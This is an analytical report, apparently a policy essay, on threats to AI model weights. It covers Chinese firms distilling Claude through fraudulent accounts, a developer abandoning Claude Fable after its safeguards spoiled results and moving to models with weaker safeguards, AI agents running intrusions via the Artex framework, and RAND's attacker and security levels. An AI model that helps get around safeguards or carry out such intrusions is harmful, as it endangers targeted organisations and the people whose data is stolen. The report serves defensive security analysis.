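Small operators can still collect large amounts of data and, as with the Tianjin data, may find buyers able to use what they cannot. Anthropic describes resellers that give people in China access to Claude, save their conversations without telling them, and sell the transcripts to AI companies. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on transcripts it had bought from such suppliers.

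### Whether the Chinese state is behind it

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have known what they were doing without ordering it, so this does not show that the companies were state actors in the sense of working under a government's direction.

One of Anthropic's findings suggests that the state did not closely direct Moonshot's campaign. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi, relaying almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic received data this way from a user it considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, who had uploaded surveillance records of someone being tracked through hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An intelligence service running the campaign would probably not have let an American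 company see those records. The episode looks more like a company taking shortcuts to keep up with its competitors, though the government could still have approved of distillation in general without knowing how Moonshot did it.

China has denied the accusations and defended the practice. When a White House memo in April 2026 accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation, the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November 2026. Anthropic and the three agencies also call distillation a legitimate method. They object to the fake identities, the stolen payment cards and the access from countries where the service is not offered. The Chinese defence does not address these objections, but it does make "theft" a contested word for the copying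 that went through paid accounts and broke only the terms of use.

### A replacement for stealing weights, or a sign of demand

For a company that wants a competitive product, distillation is in some ways better than stealing weights. It requires no break-in, and the penalty so far has mostly been a banned account. A stolen model becomes outdated, but a company can repeat distillation whenever a better model comes out. The distilled model also fits the company's own chips and software. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation is part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Sources disagree about how large a part it played. An unnamed US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

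However, distillation is a poor substitute for stealing weights when a developer withholds dangerous abilities, because it can copy only what a model will reveal to a customer. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Someone who stole Fable's weights could have removed the safeguards.

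The campaigns are also weak evidence that these companies did not have the weights of the models they were copying. A company with Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked, including the full reasoning, without thousands of fake accounts. The evidence is weak because the companies are short of advanced chips and might prefer to use Anthropic's computers even if they had the weights. An intelligence service might also have the weights and not share them.

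If Anthropic's counts are roughly right, there is clear demand for copying American models. Alibaba used two large pools of fraudulent accounts and switched to the second when Anthropic banned the first. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in the April memo that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. If he is right, successful blocking would make stealing weights more attractive, because companies that depend on American models would lose their cheapest way of copying them.

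Those companies might not be able to steal the weights themselves, but the Chinese state has stolen on behalf of industry before. Unit 61398 took manufacturing secrets from companies in the industries that the government most wanted to build up, and Mandiant inferred that the unit had staff to pass the secrets on to whoever had asked for them. A developer that makes distillation harder should therefore expect more attempts to steal its weights, by attackers who are more patient than the people who run fake accounts.

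## Threat reports: whether AI gives small groups the reach of a state

Unit 61398 had hundreds of staff and broke into at least 141 organisations over seven years. AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, can now do much of the same work, including scanning networks, writing tools and reading stolen files. If they do it well enough, a small group may not need a state's workforce. Most of the evidence dates from autumn 2026 and comes from companies and agencies that investigate intrusions.

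### The attackers Anthropic found among its users

Anthropic makes the boldest claim, in the same September 2026 report where it counted the distillation campaigns. It writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, and that the two now differ mainly in what they want. It bases this on attackers it caught using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026.

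| Attacker | Reach | Data taken |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Chinese-speaking espionage team, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Hundreds of megabytes from one company |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | About 200 customers of a single software supplier, among others | More than a terabyte from one victim |
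| Russian-speaking criminal group | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | 26 gigabytes from an earlier victim |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered | 12 to 26 gigabytes |

The activist is the best example of one person doing a team's work. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records, so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on AI access stolen from other customers.

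Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. One ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But nobody observed the same attackers working without AI, so Anthropic's investigators had to judge the size of the uplift. This is especially hard for ShinyHunters, which was already known for large thefts.

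Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it says it picked the most notable cases. These limits probably make states and criminals look more alike than they are. A careful intelligence service can run an open model such as Kimi K3 on its own machines, where no AI company will notice. The state hackers Anthropic caught were using an American company's service, so they may be among the less careful ones.

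The criminal group that attacked 30 AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. It stole working credentials from one AI supplier and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, but all of them failed. Hobbyists had reached the unreleased Mythos Preview in April through one of Anthropic's suppliers. They succeeded because they found an open route, although AI let the criminals try many more routes.

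### Artex

States, a gang and a lone attacker all used the same free program, Artex, within a few months of each other, so they can be compared more directly. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 to help organisations test their own defences. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it connects an existing AI model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. The engineer withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

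The table draws on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, which summarises an FBI alert from November.

| User of Artex | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine break-ins |
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | More than 2,250 customers of one software company | At least 162 break-ins |
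| A Chinese-speaking attacker, probably an individual | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
| A South Korean gang, seven of whose suspected members police arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records |

The security company CrowdStrike confirmed Vapor Panda activity inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 showed at least moderately convincing signs of a successful intrusion, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). By the larger count, Vapor Panda got into about as many organisations in 11 days as Mandiant recorded for Unit 61398 in seven years. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has some financial interest in the larger number.

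CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a hacker working by hand typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could send more than 1,500. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Google found criminals reselling stolen access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). At those prices, the planning would have cost between $140 and $35,000.

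However, Unit 61398 kept its access for almost a year on average, and nothing suggests that Artex helps attackers stay in a network that long. The program leaves its own name in files and accounts, and its trial and error generates hundreds of log entries. Google's analysts say that such tools "trade stealth for velocity". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that they rely on the same techniques and flaws as before, at greater speed and scale.

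If a company tightly limits outbound data, it will therefore probably notice an easily detected attacker before they finish copying a model's weights. Over an unrestricted connection, the attacker could finish within hours.

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers suspected of links to China had used Artex, an AI-powered tool, to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters repeated the report in *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, published by The Straits Times, but obtained no official confirmation. CISA and the FBI declined to comment, the White House did not immediately respond, and the Chinese embassy said that China opposes hacking. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that the extent of the breaches is unclear.

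Part of this account has official support. A few days earlier, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving Artex and similar tools, some at federal agencies. It did not name the agencies or the attackers, so the claims about the CIA, the FBI and China rest on the officials who spoke to the Times. Even if the whole account is true, it shows what AI adds to a state that has been breaking into American networks for 15 years, so the South Korean cases are better evidence about small groups.

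### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by giving them a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and a goal to reach inside it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. In May, AISI reported that a later version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

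AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the part that held a fictional company's research. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

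The test was easier than a real intrusion. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, some standard Windows defences were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The warning about security teams matters most for weight theft, because the thief's chance of success depends heavily on how likely the company is to notice.

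AISI also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, which an ordinary customer can't do. Small groups would get the same ability once an open model reached this level, since anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing. A thief who stole the weights of a model this capable would get it sooner, and could then use the model to break into another company.

That may not take long. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

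### The work AI can do for a thief

Finding unknown software flaws, or zero-days, used to take scarce specialists, which favoured states. The Chinese-speaking team in Anthropic's report had agents searching for flaws around the clock, and one line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of those may be useless. After fixes for two flaws came out in October, people posted hundreds of attack programs online that did not work. But Google counted 22 zero-day attacks in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025.

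In February, Google saw no "paradigm shift" in how state hackers used AI, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, but in November it used that phrase to describe the spread of tools like Artex. It had also found a server on which agents turned newly published security fixes into working attacks and launched them with no person involved. This automated one stage of an operation. In the cases Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, and Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents instructions at key points.

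AI can also sort stolen data, the stage at which Hofer thought that probably only intelligence services could cope with the Tianjin petabytes. The suspected Russian group used Claude to organise hundreds of gigabytes, and the activist's search engine did a similar job for one person. Both collections were far smaller than a petabyte, and having a model read that much text would still be expensive. At four bytes per token and the lowest price Google found for stolen access:

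10^15 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token = 250 trillion tokens

250 trillion tokens × $0.10 per million tokens = $25 million

Having the model read 10 petabytes would cost $250 million, which a large state could afford but a gang could not. But a gang could have the model write search software, use it to narrow a petabyte to a terabyte, and pay $25,000 for the model to read that terabyte. AI therefore weakens Hofer's argument, although no published case shows a small group using it to sort petabytes.

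### What a state still has to itself

A state has territory, laws and officers who can travel under cover, so it can do things no program can, such as tap an undersea cable, order a telecom company to hand over its records, or enter a data centre and leave with a drive. It can also protect its hackers from prosecution. Police have arrested seven suspects in the South Korean case, but the five Unit 61398 officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 worked for a government with no reason to hand them over.

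Insiders are a partial exception. According to Google, North Korea's fake IT workers use AI to write their applications and to sound convincing in interviews. A criminal could use AI the same way to get hired by an AI company or one of its suppliers. But persuading a trusted engineer to betray an employer may take years of contact, a large payment or a threat to relatives abroad. AI can help choose the engineer and write the messages, but a state is much better able to make the payment or carry out the threat.

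AI also makes states stronger. Microsoft named Salt Typhoon among the Chinese groups using Artex and also found two North Korean groups using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The suspected Russian group's agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and rewrote it until they no longer detected it. This suggests that noisiness may be a temporary weakness, and Google expects the attack tools to become stealthier.

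If AI multiplies everyone's labour equally, states keep the same proportional lead over small groups, but small groups can still become able to harm companies they couldn't before. Suppose a state unit has 500 hackers, a gang has five, and breaking into a particular company takes the work of 30. If AI lets each person do ten times as much, the state still has a hundred times the gang's capacity, but the gang can now do the work of 50 people, which is enough to break in.

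A company can run the same kind of AI agents against its own network and fix the flaws they expose before an attacker finds them. It can also plant decoys, which today's fast and careless attack agents are likely to touch. Human decisions may be the bottleneck. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems notes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. A hardware egress limit is already in force when the alert arrives, so it holds back a fast attacker while people decide what to do.

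## Expert estimates of what each kind of attacker can do

AI agents have reduced the labour an intrusion takes, but they can't physically tap a cable or work undercover as an employee. Recorded incidents are a poor guide to how much cable taps and spies help a thief, because the most capable attackers are the hardest to catch. People who have worked on attacks or defences may know more. For the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and turned their views into scores.

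The five-level scale of attackers from this work is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it unchanged in July 2026, and AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which supports a scenario of rapid AI progress, also uses it.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND grades attacking operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Operations at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can.

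| Level | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
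| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top priorities of the most capable states |

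Each of these levels describes a single operation, so one organisation can work at several of them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC4 is the limit for most countries, while the most capable countries run OC4 operations day to day. RAND estimates that they can carry out more than 100 a year. OC5 operations are much rarer, partly because of the cost. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so a billion-dollar operation would strain even that budget.

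A state intrusion can also fall below OC4. Unit 61398 compromised at least 17 new victims in one month with a staff of hundreds or perhaps thousands, so it probably had far fewer than 100 people working on many of those intrusions. An unidentified attacker could be at any of the five levels.

Insiders belong to OC3 even though they usually have much less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate. They start with access that the syndicate would have to win, and RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of how this risk grows with the number of staff. If 50 employees can read the weights, and each is 98% certain not to leak them, the chance that nobody leaks them is:

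0.98^50 = 36%

That leaves a 64% chance of at least one leak. With five employees, it would be about 10%. The 98% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes the employees decide independently. But a company with many trusted staff faces some threat at OC3 even if no criminal group or state has noticed it.

### How RAND produced the scores

Of the 32 interviewees, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government national security staff, six security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats.

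RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, such as stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. It found real examples of most of them. It also included a few that had no public evidence but that several experts vouched for, and some newer ones, mostly specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

The interviewees then estimated how likely an operation at each level was to succeed by each route. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The scores correspond to these chances of success:

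| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20 to 40% |
| 3 | 40 to 60% |
| 4 | 60 to 80% |
| 5 | Over 80% |

"Success" here means getting closer to the weights, and a thief might still need several more steps to copy them. The score combines the chances that the victim has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to try. Low willingness is presumably why a military takeover of the premises scores only 2 at OC5, even though the states at that level have armies.

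### Where states have the largest lead

The table gives the scores for a selection of routes, starting with those where the gap between OC3 and OC5 is smallest.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting a rigged portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
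| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Having many zero-days at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

On 14 of the 38 routes, a standard state operation scores no higher than a criminal syndicate or an insider. Some of these routes use spy-style equipment that is now cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

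Seven routes have a gap of at least three points between OC3 and OC5. Five are in the table: having many zero-days, wiretaps, armed break-ins, placing a candidate and evading physical controls. The other two are putting pressure on the organisation and getting it to approve the attacker's access. Apart from the zero-days, these routes depend on things a criminal group can't easily buy, such as access to communications networks, people who will work under cover, or influence over a company.

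The advantage in zero-days comes partly from money. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At the top price, a $10 million operation could buy four and a $1 million operation none. States can also use the law to obtain them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units.

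A large stock of zero-days (unknown flaws) matters because companies protect valuable assets with several layers of defence. An attacker with 50 or 100 may have one for every layer, while an attacker with one or two may get through the first layer and be stopped by the next.

Nine routes score 1 at OC3 and higher for a state:

- putting a deliberate backdoor into an access-control product or protocol
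- extracting a model by querying it
- inferring secrets from a machine's electricity use, heat or noise (side-channel attacks)
- defeating physical security built into hardware
- evading physical access controls
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
- placing a job candidate
- putting pressure on the organisation

RAND counts eight such routes in its text. That count would be right if it excluded the military takeover, the only route that scores above 1 at OC5 but at no other level. The summary's figure of "about a dozen" doesn't match the scores.

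The average score across all 38 routes is 1.3 for OC1, 1.6 for OC2, 2.7 for OC3, 3.4 for OC4 and 4.2 for OC5. These averages are crude because the scores stand for broad ranges. The biggest step is from OC2 to OC3, so by this measure a lone hacker is further behind a criminal syndicate than the syndicate is behind a standard state operation. But the OC3 average overstates what any single attacker in that category can do, because RAND scored each route for whoever in the category was best at it, and a gang has an insider's access only if it recruits one.

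Small gaps can still add up. Suppose a theft needs three steps, and take the middle of each range, 70% for a score of 4 and 90% for a score of 5. If the steps are independent, the chances of completing all three are:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

A one-point advantage at each step would make the state about twice as likely to succeed.

Some gaps may also look small because the assumed victim is an easy target. RAND asked about an average technology company with only the most basic security measures, adding a specific defence only where the attack route involved defeating it. If syndicates and states both have more than an 80% chance of tricking such a company's staff, both score 5, even if states are more likely to succeed. A company with trained staff and strong login controls might stop most syndicates but few states. The scores therefore aren't estimates of the chance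 of breaking into OpenAI or Google, and they may understate a state's advantage there.

### Storage and bandwidth on the same scale

None of the 38 routes involves moving or storing a large amount of data. RAND treats the size of the weights as making theft easier to notice, but doesn't estimate which attackers could handle that much data. The advantage states have in the scores is therefore entirely in gaining access. AI 2027's forecast partly fills this gap by defining its security levels by how fast data can leave.

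The missing comparison for storage can be calculated from RAND's budgets. At autumn 2026 prices, an OC1 hobbyist with $1,000 could buy a 4-terabyte drive for $240 and keep the weights of the GPT-4 example on it. A petabyte of bare hard drives costs at least $27,500, more than an OC2 attacker's budget. An OC3 budget of $1 million would buy at least 24 petabytes, more than twice what the anonymous seller claimed to have taken from Tianjin. Matching the 240-petabyte system that served Llama 3 would cost $9.7 million, nearly the whole budget of an OC4 operation.

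Storage costs therefore limit lone hackers to about a third of a petabyte of data and organised groups to a few tens of petabytes. Only states can afford to store more. Storage costs don't limit the theft of model weights for any of these attackers.

Time matters more under a tight egress limit. At a gigabyte a day, sending out the weights of the GPT-4 example takes 259 days, even when they are compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. That fits within the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation but would be hard to fit into the "several months" of OC3, especially since the attacker also needs time to get in and find the weights.

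### Disagreement about states

Experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders see tens of thousands of attacks at the two lowest levels every year, so they know what to expect. They see fewer at OC3, and there is "huge uncertainty" at the top levels.

Some interviewees thought that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought that no physically possible defence would. Nevo considers the first view clearly wrong, because states have broken into organisations that followed good practice. He thinks the second is somewhat overstated, because countries are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. Experts could reject both views and still disagree widely about what an AI company would have to do, particularly if it also has to run a business.

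Expert opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical access, human spying, supply chains, interception and how many zero-days a state has. All seven routes with the widest gaps between OC3 and OC5 are in these areas, so the scores are least reliable where they show states with the biggest lead.

The choice of experts may add to the problem. Only six of the 32 worked on national security for a government, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, so some of the scores for states may be based on only a few opinions. RAND describes its scores as a rough "center of mass" of the experts' opinions, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND set aside an expert's claim only when recorded attacks contradicted it.

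RAND warned that the scores might understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but it fits with the fact that some known intrusions went unnoticed for years.

States may also have methods that nobody else has thought of. Nevo's example is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking encryption that became public in the late 1980s and defeated most earlier encryption methods. IBM later revealed that it had known of the technique since about the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the NSA. An expert panel in 1980 that didn't know about the technique would have rated most encryption as far safer than it was.

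Another reason is that experts often judge an attack by its price, which can overstate the difficulty for a state. An exploit for a web browser flaw might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has the exploit can use it on one more target for much less.

RAND assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret. A company whose own government uses its intelligence services against organisations at home would be harder to protect than the scores suggest.

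### What has changed since 2024

RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific routes. It did not mark finding zero-days, which AI has since made much easier. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes agents that can now find new vulnerabilities on their own. A new panel would probably give criminal groups a score higher than 2 for having many zero-days at once.

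Most of the other wide gaps have probably changed less, since they depend on powers that AI does not provide. Placing a job candidate may be an exception. RAND gave criminal groups a score of 1 for this, but they could now use the same AI tools as North Korea's fake IT workers.

RAND's scores for distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, also look dated. They were 2 at both OC3 and OC4, and 3 at OC5. Chinese companies have since distilled American models through millions of requests, apparently without needing a state's help. A distilled model is not an exact copy, though, so whether this counts as success depends on how much of the original's ability the thief wants.

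An attack with the lowest score, 1, can still succeed, because that score means a chance of up to 20%. Reaching information through an outside vendor scores 1 at both OC1 and OC2, yet hobbyists reached Mythos Preview this way, though not its weights. One success is consistent with that score, especially if many people are trying.

AI also makes the levels harder to apply. RAND defines them partly by comparison with a number of skilled people, so a gang whose agents do the work of 100 specialists would have the labour of an OC4 operation, but not the legal cover and access to communications that the definition also includes. In 2024 a company could reasonably assume that an attacker with the labour of a state also had its powers, but now it has to consider the two separately.

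### Ideas that leak in conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scale to algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts through a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, written assessments and follow-up interviews. They list 44 routes and describe 38 as inherited from the earlier framework and six as new. The new ones include persuading staff to talk, reading screens over people's shoulders, and learning secrets from former employees.

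Both lists have 38 routes, but some of the routes differ. For example, the later list leaves out distillation and having many zero-days at once, and adds seduction. The scoring also differed. For the later list, experts answered yes or no on whether each route was feasible, and RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score on that list may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was possible, whereas in 2024 it meant that they thought it was likely to succeed.

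The experts considered human spying the most important threat. They also judged that even the least capable attackers could use several routes, including social engineering, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks rely mainly on the victim's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

Limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection for ideas, which are small enough to pass on in conversation. Workshop participants pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

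Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. This disrupts work more than protecting a file does, because researchers need to share ideas. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproof rooms were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. The intelligence experts' greater concern could reflect better information or the habits of their profession.

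Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same chips could do nearly three times as much each year. A developer that stole a year's worth of a rival's improvements could gain roughly as much as by tripling its supply of chips. It could also use those improvements in every later model, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model.

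To use a stolen training method, however, a thief needs chips, data and engineers to train a model, whereas stolen weights require only enough hardware to run them. A hobbyist who overhears the method can do little except sell it, but a state can pass it to companies that already have the chips and staff. A state's advantage with the smallest assets therefore lies in recruiting people who know the ideas and in using those ideas.

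## Assessments of AI companies' defences

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its five levels of attacker, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop level 3 attackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or slightly below. If that is right, they can expect to stop many criminals but not a state that makes a serious effort. How reliable the rating is depends on what each level requires and who assessed the companies.

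### What the levels require

SL1 should stop amateurs, and a company meets much of it by using modern devices and a large cloud provider. SL2 means following ordinary good practice everywhere, and should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. It includes no measures against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The table compares the three higher levels.

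| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it should stop | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Storage of the weights | Dedicated machines under central control | Isolated storage, with limits on output built into hardware | A network with no outside connection, except where the model serves customers |
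| How staff work with the weights | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialised hardware | Through very few, strictly limited connections |
| Physical protection | Guards or locks, and sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices nearby | Supervision of everyone who enters, and rigorous inspection of devices |
| Suppliers | As secure as the company itself | Audits of the code in all hardware | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
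| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already have an unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day or a job at the company. It therefore reduces the number of people, programs and connections with access to the weights. Staff run the model through an interface that doesn't give them the weights file, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person.

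At SL4 the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of flaws in them years before the public does. It also tries to steal its own weights, with automated tools and by hand. RAND recommends that such a company hire people who have dealt with intelligence agencies, vet its investors, and periodically test its employees' integrity. The security team needs the authority to refuse other departments' requests for exceptions.

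SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip is working on it. Without it, someone who controls a server may be able to read the weights whenever the model runs, even if the company encrypts them in storage. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement. It was not ready for production then, but they expected it to be feasible soon.

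The number of independent layers doubles at each step. Suppose an attacker gets through any one layer half the time. The chance of getting through all of them is:

two layers: 0.5^2 = 25%

four layers: 0.5^4 = 6%

eight layers: 0.5^8 = 0.4%

A state with a large stock of zero-days might have a 90% chance of getting through each layer. Its chance of getting through all of them would then be 81% with two layers, 66% with four and 43% with eight, so defending against it requires stronger layers as well as more of them. The calculation also assumes that the layers are independent, but one bribed administrator could undo several at once.

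Some experts told RAND that model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. On Nevo's illustrative figures, cutting access from 50 people to 20 would lower the chance of at least one leak from 64% to 33%. Better interfaces reduce the conflict between access and security, since an engineer who can run the model but can't copy it poses less of a risk.

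They also had a "heated debate" about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered this an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The later experiments on compressing a model's answers support the first view, at least for services that send out only text.

### How far away SL5 is

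RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 "is currently not possible". SL5 is also defined more cautiously than the other levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them.

Under SL5, even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers could not plug in a laptop to diagnose a broken production system. The company would also guard its executives, and it would add noise or delays to its machines' behaviour so that a spy could not infer secrets from the machines' timing or emissions.

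The main technical problem is serving customers from a system this isolated. RAND suggests developing something like a hardware security module, a device that banks use to hold encryption keys. The module uses a key but never releases it, and an AI version would do the same with weights. RAND says it left out measures that need novel research, so the remaining work is mostly development. RAND also expects companies to need help from the national security community.

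RAND's chapter on the security levels gives no prices, but it says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next and that some of the work for SL5 may take years. It generally advises companies to finish one level before spending on the next, but it advises those that need to reach a higher level quickly to start the slowest measures early.

Spending heavily on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a company guards its main copy of the weights perfectly but leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal the second copy. An overall rating can therefore hide a lot of variation. A company could have several SL4 measures and still fail to meet SL3.

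### The ratings reported in December 2026

The Financial Times cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a summary published by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

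Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that AI companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and expert help. She said the main improvements would be isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains and restricting staff access, but warned that these could slow development.

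Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

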